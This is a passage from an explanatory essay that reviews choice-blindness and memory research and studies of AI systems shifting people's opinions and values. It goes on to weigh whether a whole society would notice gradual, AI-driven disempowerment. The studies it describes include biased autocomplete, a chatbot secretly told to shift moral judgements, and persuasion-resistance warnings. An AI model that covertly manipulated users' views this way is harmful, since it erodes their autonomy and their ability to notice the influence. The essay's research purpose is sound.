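Most people seem to have had stable opinions, since the answers that were not altered hardly moved on average over the week. This matters because if people accepted the false answers for lack of a real opinion, as with Converse's non-attitudes, the experiments would be weak evidence about values. In the moral survey, the original ratings that people failed to defend were also not close to neutral. They averaged 2.8 below the midpoint of the nine-point scale and 7.2 above it, and people missed 31 per cent of the reversals even when they had chosen a 1 or a 9.

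Weak opinions still explain part of the result. In both 2018 experiments, people were clearly more confident in the answers they corrected than in the ones they accepted. But in the first experiment, people who had been more confident in an original answer did not shift their views noticeably less after the switch.

### Whether people noticed and said nothing

Participants might also have been too polite to object, or might not have been paying attention. Inattention is an unlikely explanation for the survey results, because people read each statement aloud and told the experimenter where they stood. In an early computer version of the face experiment, eye-tracking showed that people looked at the pictures both before and after choosing.

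A better objection is that people noticed the change but were too polite to say so. Hall's team tried to make it easy to speak up in the 2012 survey. They told people there was no time limit and nobody would judge their opinions, and anyone could say they had ticked the wrong box. The researchers also thought that people who had just argued against their own views would be tempted to claim they had noticed, which would make the detection rate too high.

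Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, found that many people notice that their choice has been switched but don't say so. They showed 41 people 30 pairs of colour photographs and asked which of each pair was more beautiful. For eight pairs, the computer then showed the rejected photograph as the person's choice, and the person had to explain why they had chosen it. People objected to 56 per cent of the switches at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, people looked through all the pairs and picked out 83 per cent of the switches they had not objected to.

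Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for them. The explanations those eight gave were therefore deliberate rather than confabulated.

The researchers also measured people's pupils, which widen when something surprises them. On average the pupils widened more for switched photographs than for others, whether or not the person had objected.

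When 23 people did the same task with faces, the difference was much smaller. They later identified only 29 per cent of the switches they had let pass, and wrongly identified about 9 per cent of the unswitched pairs as switched. Strangers' faces are hard to remember, which probably explains part of the 2005 result.

Identifying a switch afterwards doesn't prove that a person noticed it at the time. Someone looking at the pair again may work out which photograph she would have chosen, and Grassi's team accept that such inferences could have affected their results. The pupil measurements don't depend on memory, but they can't show that the person was aware of being surprised. The experiments were also small, and a computer switched eight of each person's picture choices, which gives people more chances to become suspicious than two altered survey answers do.

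Politeness is a weaker explanation for the 2018 results. People who were only being polite had little reason to keep reporting the false view a week later, on a paper questionnaire that mixed the old statements with new ones. Grassi's team suggest that people in such experiments knowingly change their minds when they see the other answer, and that their memory of the original then fades. The change of attitude would still be real, but people would have been aware of it when it happened, giving them a chance to notice that the larger argument doesn't account for.

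### Who catches a switch

People caught far more switches in some experiments than in others. In one study in the table, *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2019), Strandberg, Hall and colleagues asked 118 people about political issues and switched three of each person's answers. The table also includes *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), which reports two experiments on opinions about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump during the 2016 election.

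| Experiment | What the researchers switched | Share caught at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, 2005 | Photographs of faces, by hand | 13% |
| Hall and colleagues, 2012 | Moral opinions, on paper | 41% |
| Strandberg and colleagues, 2018, first experiment | Political opinions, on a tablet | 48% |
| Strandberg and colleagues, 2018, second experiment | Political opinions, on a tablet | 50% |
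| Strandberg and colleagues, 2019 | Political opinions, on a tablet | 58% |
| *Depolarizing American voters*, first experiment | Opinions of candidates, on paper | 12% |
| *Depolarizing American voters*, second experiment | Opinions of candidates, without the magic trick | 41% |
| Grassi and colleagues, 2025, first experiment | Colour photographs, on a computer | 56% |
| Grassi and colleagues, 2025, second experiment | Photographs of faces, on a computer | 60% |

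When political opinions were recorded on a tablet, people caught about half of the switches, and sometimes more. So people defend new views as their own only part of the time, even over a few minutes. The figures may differ partly because people could imagine a mistake more easily in some experiments than in others. The American researchers point out that people know computers go wrong, but have never seen a paper form change its contents. When a paper form shows an answer they don't remember giving, they can more easily believe it is theirs.

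The 2019 experiment tested which people catch the switches. A week beforehand, participants answered questions about how much they like to be consistent, how much they enjoy hard thinking, and how interested and involved they were in politics. During the survey they also said how important each issue was to them and how committed they were to their view. Only the extremity of the original answer clearly predicted whether they corrected the false one, but the sample was small, and the estimates for commitment and importance pointed in the same direction. People with extreme opinions also tend to be confident of them, so it is hard to tell whether extremity or confidence protects them.

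In the second 2018 experiment, people who did better on a short test of careful reasoning caught more switches, while political involvement made no clear difference. In the moral survey, people missed some switches even when their original answer was extreme, a 1 or a 9.

Personal stakes seem to help people notice switches in some cases. Grassi's team cite studies in which children caught about 85 per cent of switches between familiar brands of chocolate, and adults noticed almost every change to their answers about their own rule-breaking. But *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014) found no such effect.

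People who caught a switch seldom understood what had happened, and almost none suspected the experimenters. When the 2019 participants corrected an answer, in 37 per cent of cases they thought they had misread the question or the scale, and in 34 per cent they blamed the equipment. In the other 29 per cent, they thought they had changed their minds, although they had moved their answers back close to where they had been.

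The sense that something is wrong can also mislead. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted when they reached it through the wrong movement. Their later preferences also changed.

The general principles in the 2012 survey were the closest these experiments came to testing values. The researchers expected people to miss more reversals on principles than on current disputes, because abstract principles leave more room for exceptions. People corrected 44 per cent of the reversals on principles and 50 per cent of those on disputes, a difference that could be due to chance. In 2018, Strandberg's team wrote that it was still unknown whether people could become more altruistic, fair or patriotic by arguing for false beliefs about their own values.

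## Whether people notice when an AI system changes their views

The third premise of the larger argument is that people do not notice when AI systems are influencing them. Noticing at the time would make up for a poor memory. A man who realises that a chatbot has just talked him out of an opinion can tell his wife that evening, and she may remember it a year later even if he doesn't.

Suppose someone uses an AI system to help write a letter to a newspaper about fracking, and the system is biased in favour of fracking. They might think the system is even-handed (unseen bias), believe it had no effect on their thinking (unseen influence), or not realise that they support fracking more than they did last month (unseen change).

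He can make any of these mistakes without the others. He may notice the bias and feel sure he has allowed for it, but still be influenced. He may know that he has become more favorable to fracking, but attribute this to the thinking he did for the letter. Researchers therefore need to ask him separately whether the system was balanced, whether it influenced him, and what he thought before. They can check his last answer only if they recorded his initial rating.

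### Autocomplete that takes a side

Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI writing assistant that he had biased for or against social media. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that these people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without one. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

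Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral candidate at Cornell University, extended this work with Jakesch and four others in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes the experiments. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another used an application resembling an ordinary word processor, where GPT-3.5 offered phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which writers could accept by pressing the tab key. A third group read a fixed list of GPT-3.5's arguments before writing.

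Everyone then answered a survey that hid the question about testing among unrelated ones. On a five-point scale, people who had used the autocomplete were nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than people who had written unaided. The fixed list moved people less. About 30 per cent of the autocomplete group accepted none of the suggested words, and their attitudes shifted too. They are not a random sample, but they were probably more likely than others to disagree with the suggestions, which would make the shift look smaller.

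The second experiment had 1,097 participants, who gave their opinions weeks before writing. Each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and conservative on the other two. People's attitudes moved from their initial ratings towards the assistant's position, while the control group's did not. Regression to the mean can't explain this, because the researchers fixed the direction of the bias by topic, whatever the person thought at the start.

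When asked directly about bias and influence, most people who saw the biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most completely disagreed that it had influenced their thinking or their arguments.

These answers are weaker evidence than they seem. Someone who has moved towards the assistant's position will tend to find that position reasonable. People who deny being influenced can also be right. An average shift of just under half a point could mean that 45 per cent of people moved by one point and the rest did not move, so a majority could truthfully deny any influence. The real pattern was probably less tidy, but averages can't show whether the people who moved were the ones who denied it.

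Press reports went beyond what these questions covered. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes participants as unaware that their opinions had shifted, and Scientific American gives a similar account. The paper's abstract claims only that most people were unaware of the bias and of the influence. A person could deny that the assistant influenced her and still know that her opinion had changed. Participants in the second experiment had given their initial ratings weeks earlier, so the researchers could have asked them to recall those ratings, but none of these accounts mentions such a question.

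### Why writing the words oneself may matter

The autocomplete had more effect than the fixed list, though both contained similar arguments. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to find the cause, but suggested three possible explanations. People may have adjusted their attitudes to relieve cognitive dissonance. They may have inferred their attitudes from their own essays, as Bem's self-perception theory predicts. Or the suggestions may have kept them thinking about one side's arguments, which is called biased scanning.

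If biased scanning were the whole explanation, reading a list of the same arguments should have worked about as well as the suggestions. It didn't, which counts against biased scanning but doesn't rule it out, because people saw the whole list before they started writing, whereas each suggestion appeared as they were deciding what to say next. The 39-laboratory replication, in which arguing for higher tuition fees made students more favourable to them, supports the idea that writing has some effect of its own.

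People might also miss an assistant's influence because they regard the text as their own. When a writer accepts a suggested phrase, it becomes part of an essay that she has signed and perhaps defended. If she later rereads the essay to find out what she thought, she can't see which sentences came from the assistant. In the choice blindness experiments, people who accepted a false answer later moved towards it. Their answers had been secretly altered, whereas the writer has less reason to suspect outside influence because she chose to add the assistant's words herself.

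None of this explains why the views of people who accepted no suggestions also changed. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, offers a possible explanation. A writer only has to see that a suggestion is wrong to reject it, but to notice that the suggestions have changed which questions seem worth asking, she has to compare her present sense of the problem with her earlier one. She may reject every sentence and still spend the essay responding to points in the suggestions.

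*Reactive Writers* (2026) argues that an assistant that suggests text as a person types must offer some framings, examples and arguments rather than others, even if no bias is intended. For the study, researchers interviewed 19 people while each watched a replay of their own writing session. The replay let them see what they had typed before a suggestion appeared, which few people could reconstruct from memory.

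Requarth also describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The altered prices influenced the agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted that the price had affected them, but the agents largely denied it. Their experience let them give a more plausible explanation, based on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

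However, people may accept an assistant's words even when they notice that the words distort their views. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 669 writers had to acknowledge a pop-up notice before they edited an AI-written paragraph of their political opinion, and again before they chose which version they preferred. Some of the notices warned that AI tends to make a person's political opinion seem more extreme. The notices had no reliable effect on how often people edited the text or preferred it to their own. Without a notice, 57.8 per cent had preferred the AI version. Some writers may have recognised the distortion and accepted it in return for clearer prose. The study measured which text people would put their name to, not whether their attitudes changed.

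### A chatbot that discussed right and wrong

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested the moral judgements of 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Each person read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and rated from 1 to 9 how immoral each one was. After each rating they spoke to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again. In four rounds the chatbot discussed the scenario, and in the other four a second chatbot talked about something neutral, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

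The chatbot had hidden instructions to make participants more lenient if their first rating was above 5 and stricter if it was below 5, without revealing which it was trying to do. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the scenarios again. The table gives the average ratings.

| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot encouraged a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
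| Chatbot encouraged a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the conversations changed people's moral values and that the effect grew over the two weeks. But the ratings two weeks later did not differ significantly from those just after the conversation, so the evidence shows at most that the effect lasted. They also give the largest effect at two weeks as 2.07 standard deviations in the abstract but 2.27 in the results.

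The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, which is also where regression to the mean would take them. To check for this, the researchers split the neutral conversations by initial rating. Ratings in both halves stayed the same over the five minutes between the first two ratings, so regression does not explain the immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, however, high ratings in the neutral condition fell significantly, while the ratings the chatbot had already lowered did not change. Teng and colleagues take this as proof that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between persuaded and unpersuaded people narrowed, and they don't report how much of it was left.

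The neutral conversations are also a loose comparison, because they were about pets, not the scenario. Thinking about a nepotistic manager for five minutes might soften a harsh verdict even without persuasion. The study tested verdicts on particular acts, although its title refers to values. It used scenarios that pilot participants had rated as moderately immoral, with moderate confidence, so that ratings could move in either direction.

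Teng and colleagues use two ratings to infer that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them. After each round, people rated how much they liked the chatbot and how convincing they found it, and the two chatbots scored about the same. But a person could know that a chatbot was trying to change her mind and still find it as convincing as one that had chatted about cats. With 53 participants, the study could also have missed a modest difference in the ratings.

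Nobody asked participants whether the chatbot was biased, whether it had influenced them or what they had answered at first. When they rated the scenario again straight after the conversation, many probably knew that they had changed, because someone who moves from a 7 to a 6 in about five minutes is likely to remember the 7. The rating two weeks later would have been a much better time to test whether people remembered their original view, because by then they would probably have forgotten the number.

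### Systems with no instruction to persuade

Researchers had told the assistants in these experiments to lean one way, but most people use systems that nobody has given a position on fracking or nepotism. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) studied this more ordinary case with 4,088 Americans and six widely used models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Participants rated a set of policy proposals from 0 to 10, discussed the topic with one of the models, and rated the proposals again. A control group, made up of a quarter of the participants, talked about travel instead.

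The researchers compared the results with four deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the same survey again. Across 65 proposals, conversations with the models tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had. Conversations about travel had no such effect. If deliberation is a good way to change one's mind, this suggests that the models' influence was good on the whole. Unlike the polls, however, the conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together.

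Around 44 per cent of the people who discussed the policies said that talking to the model had changed their views. This is the closest any of these studies came to asking people whether their views had changed, and the figure is much higher than the larger argument would suggest. Influence is often easy to see in this format, because the person asks a question, reads the answer and notices something new in it.

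The figure does not show that these people were right. A single question covered both whether their views had changed and whether the model was responsible. Individual ratings moved by about 0.9 of a point on the political questions and 1.3 on questions about AI policy, but some of that is the random variation that appears whenever people answer the same question twice. Hewitt and colleagues report the perceived and measured changes separately, so readers cannot tell whether the people who reported a change were the ones whose ratings moved. Like the other researchers, they did not ask participants afterwards what their initial ratings had been. Participants had given those ratings shortly before the conversation, so many would still have remembered them.

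AI can also influence people when neither side is discussing a policy. The experiment in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) comes closer to measuring values than any other here. The researchers asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in a city where one's partner does not want to live. After writing their advice each time, participants answered part of a Schwartz values questionnaire. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers had instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything, and the instructions did not mention any values.

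The researchers scored each person on how much weight they gave to personal values, such as success and independence, compared with social ones, such as tradition and care for others. On a six-point scale, people who had talked to a model moved 0.31 to 0.43 points further towards personal values than people who had read the summary. All three models had about the same effect. After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had disappeared.

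This shift did not last, so it is not value drift as defined here. It could still matter to someone who decides whether to take the job before it fades. Rahman and colleagues did not test whether the effects of many such conversations add up. They note that the conversations took longer than reading the summary, so extra time spent thinking may explain part of the shift.

This kind of change would be especially hard to notice. Each part of the questionnaire used different questions, and a person's position was the difference between the average of seven answers and the average of ten others, a number participants never saw. A participant might remember being unusually sympathetic to ambition that afternoon, but she had no earlier rating to compare with her current one. Rahman and colleagues did not ask whether she felt any change.

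They did ask people how intelligent, likeable and trustworthy the models seemed, among other things, but the answers did not predict whose priorities had shifted. Hewitt and colleagues found something similar when they compared models. People rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most qualities, but it changed their opinions about as much. A person's impression of a system therefore seems to be a poor guide to its effect on them. This is another reason to doubt Teng and colleagues' inference from equal ratings, because people who like two chatbots equally may have had their views changed by only one of them, whether or not they realise it.

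### Why a warning worked in one setting and failed in another

In Williams-Ceci and her colleagues' second experiment, telling participants that the suggestions were biased, either before they wrote or immediately afterwards, did not reduce the shift in their attitudes. The researchers had expected people who knew about the bias to resist the suggestions.

Requarth recalls a similar result from 1997, when B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass of Stanford University had people play a guessing game with a computer that praised some of them. They repeatedly told some of the praised players that the praise had nothing to do with how well they were playing. Those players still felt better about themselves than players who got neutral feedback, and they rated the computer as more competent. Requarth also mentions a newer study in which people who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately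 when they used ChatGPT on law school admission questions.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, report a warning that worked, although the results above suggested that warnings were useless. The paper, dated September 2026, has not yet been peer reviewed. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans stated their view on a political subject, talked to a model instructed to change it, and stated their view again. The subject was housing in the first experiment and one of fifteen national issues in the second. Before the conversation, some people read a short notice saying that such models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may present only one side.

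Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48 per cent. In the second experiment, also telling participants which side the model would take did not help significantly more than the general warning alone. People who had read the warning trusted AI about as much as those who had not.

The reduction of one half depends on how the researchers combine the results. They calculated a percentage for each topic and type of conversation and then averaged the percentages. When they averaged the raw differences instead, the warning removed about 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, roughly a quarter of the average shift of about 8.4 points without a warning. That average shift is very uncertain and could be anywhere from 0.5 to 16.3 points. Both estimates of the reduction could also be too low, because the models nearly always argued against the person's first answer,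 so some of the apparent change was regression to the mean, which no warning can prevent.

Participants may also have reported less change than they felt. Someone who has just read that a machine may try to manipulate her could be reluctant to admit that it succeeded, especially as she remembers the number she gave a few minutes earlier. Students in the television experiment reported less change when they had just heard their old answers. One of the five questions in the housing experiment asked people to choose which of two charities should receive a donation. Answers to that question are harder to explain as attempts to save face, but the researchers averaged them with answers to the other four.

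If the warning did work, it may have worked there and not with autocomplete because people can more easily recognise and resist persuasion from a chatbot. Orchinik and Rand based their warning on a theory from marketing and psychology that people resist persuasion once they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them. A person can easily see a chatbot that disagrees with her as an opponent, and she can argue back or ask for the other side. Autocomplete suggests the next few words of her own sentence. Even if she knows the suggestions are biased, she has nobody to argue with and is trying to finish an essay.

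The warnings also differed in content. Orchinik and Rand's notice warned that someone may have told the model to persuade. According to Naaman, participants in the autocomplete experiment learned that the AI was, or would be, biased. A biased source can still be honest, so a warning about bias may prompt less resistance than one about manipulation. Williams-Ceci suspects that timing matters too, and that a warning may have to appear beside each suggestion to have any effect.

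A more mundane explanation is that the autocomplete experiment was too small to detect a partial benefit. Orchinik and Rand's second experiment had 1,216 people in three groups, and the effect of the general warning alone just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The autocomplete experiment divided 1,097 people among at least four groups. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving people the same warning and randomly assigning them to either a conversation or a writing task on the same subject.

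Warnings make the third premise less secure, because a society that knows its systems may be persuading it can resist some of the persuasion. They help much less once people's views have changed, because people can't learn from a warning whether their views have moved or what they used to be. In the pandemic study, paying people to remember affected their recall more than telling them about other people's errors did.

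### Regret as evidence of a distorted value

Experiments can compare people who used an AI system with people who did not. Studies of real conversations lack this comparison and usually have no initial rating of the person's views, so researchers need some other sign that a person's values have been affected. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers worked. They used software that summarised the conversations without showing them to anyone.

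They looked for interactions that could leave a person with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not authentically their own, or with actions that do not match their values. One of their examples is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. He knows that the forest is ecologically important, but as he discusses it with an AI assistant, he comes under unconscious pressure to put economic needs ahead of ecological ones, or the reverse. He ends up with accurate beliefs about the forest but a value judgement that is not authentically his own.

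Most of Sharma and colleagues' figures measure whether a conversation could have this effect, because a transcript rarely shows what users value or what they do next. For instance, a user who asks the assistant to decide whether her partner is a bad person is leaving a moral judgement to it. Severe cases of the most common type, a distorted view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

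Evidence that harm had actually occurred had to come from what the users themselves wrote. Some users had acted on conspiracy theories that the assistant had endorsed. Others had sent personal messages that the assistant drafted and later regretted sending them, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". When a user's values are at stake, this kind of evidence in effect shows harm only if she regrets what she said or did and sees that it was not really hers.

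A test like this can't count people who never notice. Suppose that AI systems distort the value judgements of 1,000 users, that 400 of them notice, and that half of those regret it. If one in ten of the people with regrets mentions it to the assistant in the same conversation, the researchers will find 20 of the 1,000 cases. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single conversations, so they would miss anyone who had second thoughts a month later or told only a friend.

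The undercount is also worst when users' values have changed most completely. A man who still values the forest can regret a letter that an assistant helped him write against it. If his conversations with the assistant have changed his values, he will judge the letter by the new ones and not regret it. The count of regrets could then fall as the assistant's influence grew, because more users had come to agree with what it wrote for them.

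Regret doesn't prove that a value was distorted either. A woman may wish she had not sent an AI-drafted message because it got an angry reply, even if it said exactly what she meant. User approval is also a poor way for a company to find these cases. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with more potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. They suggest that people's short-term preferences may conflict with their longer-term interests, or that people may like to defer to someone else.

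Counting potential instead of regret avoids some of these problems, because a user can hand over a judgement without regretting it. But this method can only detect influence that is visible in the transcript. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, participants' priorities shifted even though the models gave no verdicts and left every decision to them. A reader of those conversations would have had little reason to flag them.

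### What nobody asked

The table shows what each study measured. "Not reported" means that the published accounts describe no such question.

| Study | Did people see the bias? | Did they see the influence? | Did they see that their view moved? | Did they recall an initial rating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, autocomplete | Asked; most did not | Asked; most denied it | Not reported | Not reported |
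| Teng and colleagues, moral scenarios | Inferred from ratings of the chatbots | Inferred in the same way | Not asked | Not asked |
| Hewitt and colleagues, policy discussion | Asked only how accurate the answers seemed | Asked; about 44% reported a change | Same question | Not reported |
| Rahman and colleagues, value priorities | Asked only for opinions of the model | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
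| Orchinik and Rand, political persuasion | Some people read a warning | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Sharma and colleagues, real conversations | Not asked | Only if the user mentioned it | Only if the user mentioned it | No initial rating existed |

The last column has no results, because no study has yet combined the research on memory with the research on AI influence. Researchers could easily do this by following Wolfe and Williams's design with a biased writing assistant in place of the article. The second experiment by Williams-Ceci and her colleagues already had initial ratings, a delay and a control group, so it needed only one more question, asking participants to recall their initial ratings.

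Earlier findings suggest that people would notice less than half of a change in their views caused by an AI system. In the spanking experiments and among American voters in 2016, people misremembered their earlier views and so missed roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the change. If people missed the same share of a half-point shift on a five-point scale, the average person would perceive a change of 0.15 to 0.2 of a point, and most people would report that they had always held their current view.

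This prediction might fail. A person who remembers writing an essay with an AI system could connect the change in her views to that event. The students who read about spanking also had an event to connect with their change, though it helped them little. She might also suspect the assistant and overcorrect, recalling a bigger change than there was. Her suspicion would help only if she had noticed the assistant's bias, and most people in the autocomplete experiments thought the assistant was balanced.

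## From individual memory to a whole society's picture of its past

The memory experiments compare what one person recalls with what that person said before. The larger argument is about a whole society, so it depends on its fourth premise, that people's memory errors do not cancel out across a population.

### Who says that a society could not see the drift

In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe what they call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small advances in AI, without a sudden takeover. They argue that AI "can weaken" human control over these systems as it replaces human labour and thinking. They also expect AI to give states unprecedented influence over culture, which might make it harder for people to coordinate and resist. These claims are cautious, and they concern control more than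 perception, since people could see their influence shrinking and still be unable to stop it.

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), a workshop paper that builds on theirs, makes the stronger claim. Sahoo argues that people notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop counting, but that cultural disempowerment is "self-concealing", because culture shapes the wants and values people would use to judge it. He sometimes hedges this, writing that a culture that has drifted away from human flourishing "may not be recognised as such by the very humans it has captured", and that the drift "may never trigger the subjective experience of loss that would motivate resistance". Elsewhere he says without hedging that people can in principle recognise economic and political disempowerment, but not cultural disempowerment.

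Sahoo defines memetic capture as a process in which AI agents displace the ways people create, select and contest their culture, until culture no longer mainly serves people and they can no longer recognise the displacement. A displacement that people recognised would not count as memetic capture, so the definition is not evidence of how often people would fail to notice one.

Sahoo's reasoning is also about approval, not memory, and people can approve of a change that they remember. A man who gave up meat approves of his new standard and can probably name the year he adopted it. People also noticed the changes in Sahoo's own examples. He says that recommendation algorithms radicalised political debate and eroded trust within a decade, and many people have complained about this. He also describes "Sydney", a volatile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Newspapers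 reported on it within weeks. He could answer that these were early and shallow cases.

Other researchers are less definite. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, raise ethical questions about cultural drift caused by AI and the limits of people's power to shape their own culture. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) defines drift as a gradual, "often unnoticed" shift from a baseline, and extends the idea from single users to small groups and whole populations.

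Some writers on AI risk assume that people notice changes in their values. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), anyone who reflects on their life will probably find that they have desires they once lacked. *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, an online essay, predicts that AI systems promoting unusual values by persuasion and other open means would be "much more visible" than systems that hide their aims until they can seize power. But people can see a persuader and miss its effect on them, as many users of biased autocomplete apparently did.

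None of these works measures whether a population notices a change in its values, so the claim has to be tested indirectly, by working out how individual memory errors combine across a population and by looking at how well people know their society's past.

### One million memories

Suppose that a million people rate the importance of privacy from 1 to 9, and that over ten years every one of them drops from 7 to 6. Their memories hide 60 per cent of the change, about the share found among American voters in 2016. Each person's recollection also contains a random error, typically 2 points in either direction, which is independent of everyone else's. Averaged over the population, the formula for the hidden share becomes

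average perceived change = (1 − w) × average real change − average random error

The average random error is typically 2 divided by the square root of the number of people, but adding people doesn't shrink the error caused by the shared pull towards the present.

| Number of memories averaged | Typical random error | Error from the shared pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
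| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.6 |

Random error affects one person's recollection more than the pull does. When the recollections of the million are averaged, the pull is 300 times as large as the typical random error in that average. People would recall an average fall of 0.4 points when the real fall was 1 point, and adding more people would reduce the random error but not the pull.

The same arithmetic is also a problem for the larger argument, because averaging preserves whatever part of the change people do remember. If 95 per cent of the change were missing from memory, the million people would on average recall a fall of 0.05, which is still 25 times the typical random error in that average. Unless all of it were missing, their average recollection would still show the direction of the change, but someone would have to survey many people to see it. A person who could ask only a hundred acquaintances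 might detect a fall of 0.4, but could not distinguish a fall of 0.05 from random error.

People's random errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since they watch the same programmes and hear the same stories about the past. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of 0.1, the typical error of the average never falls below 2 × √0.1, or about 0.63 points, however many people take part. An error of that size could hide the remaining 0.4, but it could equally make the fall look much bigger than it was, so shared errors can mislead a society without hiding the change.

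If 200,000 people in a population of a million abandon a value, and only one in six of them remembers doing so, about 33,000 people still know that they changed. In the American study of party identification, at most one in six of the people who changed remembered it. This is probably an underestimate, because some of the changes in that study were random. A society would miss the drift only if those 33,000 people kept quiet or went unheard.

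### People who moved apart and people who stayed

In the example above, everyone moved in the same direction. Suppose instead that the million people all start at 5, and that 300,000 move up to 7, 300,000 move down to 3 and the rest stay at 5. The average is 5 before and after, and the average recollection is also 5, so the averages show neither the changes in attitude nor the errors in memory.

Yet the two groups that moved started level and are now 4 points apart. With a hidden share of 0.6, one group remembers starting at 6.2 and the other at 3.8, so together they remember a gap of 2.4. They believe that the society was always divided and has become somewhat more so. These errors cancel in the average but still distort the picture of the past. Vaccinated and unvaccinated Germans likewise misremembered their fear of the virus in opposite directions. If the society's two groups compare their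 memories, however, their disagreement about the past may alert them to the change.

People may also look for change in the wrong place. *Respondents with more extreme views show moderation of opinions in multi-year surveys* reports that Americans and Dutch people with extreme views tended to become more moderate over several years. But people asked to judge others' views on affirmative action, wealth redistribution and gay marriage expected those with extreme views to be the least likely to change. Some of the moderation could be regression to the mean, but if part of it is real, people who assume that extreme views are fixed will miss it.

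The 400,000 people who stayed at 5 correctly report that they have not changed, so they add little to the average recollection. They are more useful for noticing changes in other people. A woman who used to agree with her sister about privacy and now argues with her about it has evidence that one of them has changed her mind, though she may not be able to tell which. Her sister may insist that she always thought this way, and the woman may herself infer her sister's old opinion from the new one. The memory experiments asked people only about their own earlier answers, so they don't show whether people remember a relative's old views more accurately.

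The argument that a society might not notice AI changing its values is strongest when few people remain who can see that others have changed. An AI system that reached almost everyone would leave few such witnesses, and *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* points out that people who use AI also influence people who don't. Where some groups take up AI much later than others, many people will still be able to see that their neighbours have changed.

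### When nobody changes their mind

A society's values can also change without any individual's values changing, because older people die and younger people with different values take their place. This is called generational replacement.

Suppose that 60 per cent of a million adults put privacy above convenience. Over 25 years, 400,000 of the million die, at the same rate on both sides of the question, and 400,000 young adults replace them. Only 30 per cent of the newcomers put privacy first. The population now has 360,000 older people and 120,000 younger ones who put privacy first, or 48 per cent. Support has fallen by 12 points, yet everyone could truthfully tell a pollster that they had not changed their mind. The hidden share has no meaning here, because no individual changed their mind and so there was no change to misremember. Perfect memories would not reveal the fall either, since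 the newcomers who don't put privacy first never did.

Lasting changes in a society's values may come largely from its young people. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), a paper on simulated societies of AI agents, cites research which found that people's core values stay fairly stable throughout adulthood, although some priorities shift moderately. Adults' values do sometimes adapt, as those of Polish migrants to Britain did. But if most adults change little, the experiments on misremembered attitudes would tell us less about how a society's values change in lasting ways.

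People can notice generational replacement without records, because older and younger people disagree while both are alive. In the example, 60 per cent of older people put privacy first and 30 per cent of younger people do, and families would probably notice the difference. They could easily misread it. Parents may assume that their children will put privacy first when they are older, and parents are sometimes right about this kind of thing. The disagreement also disappears once the older group has died.

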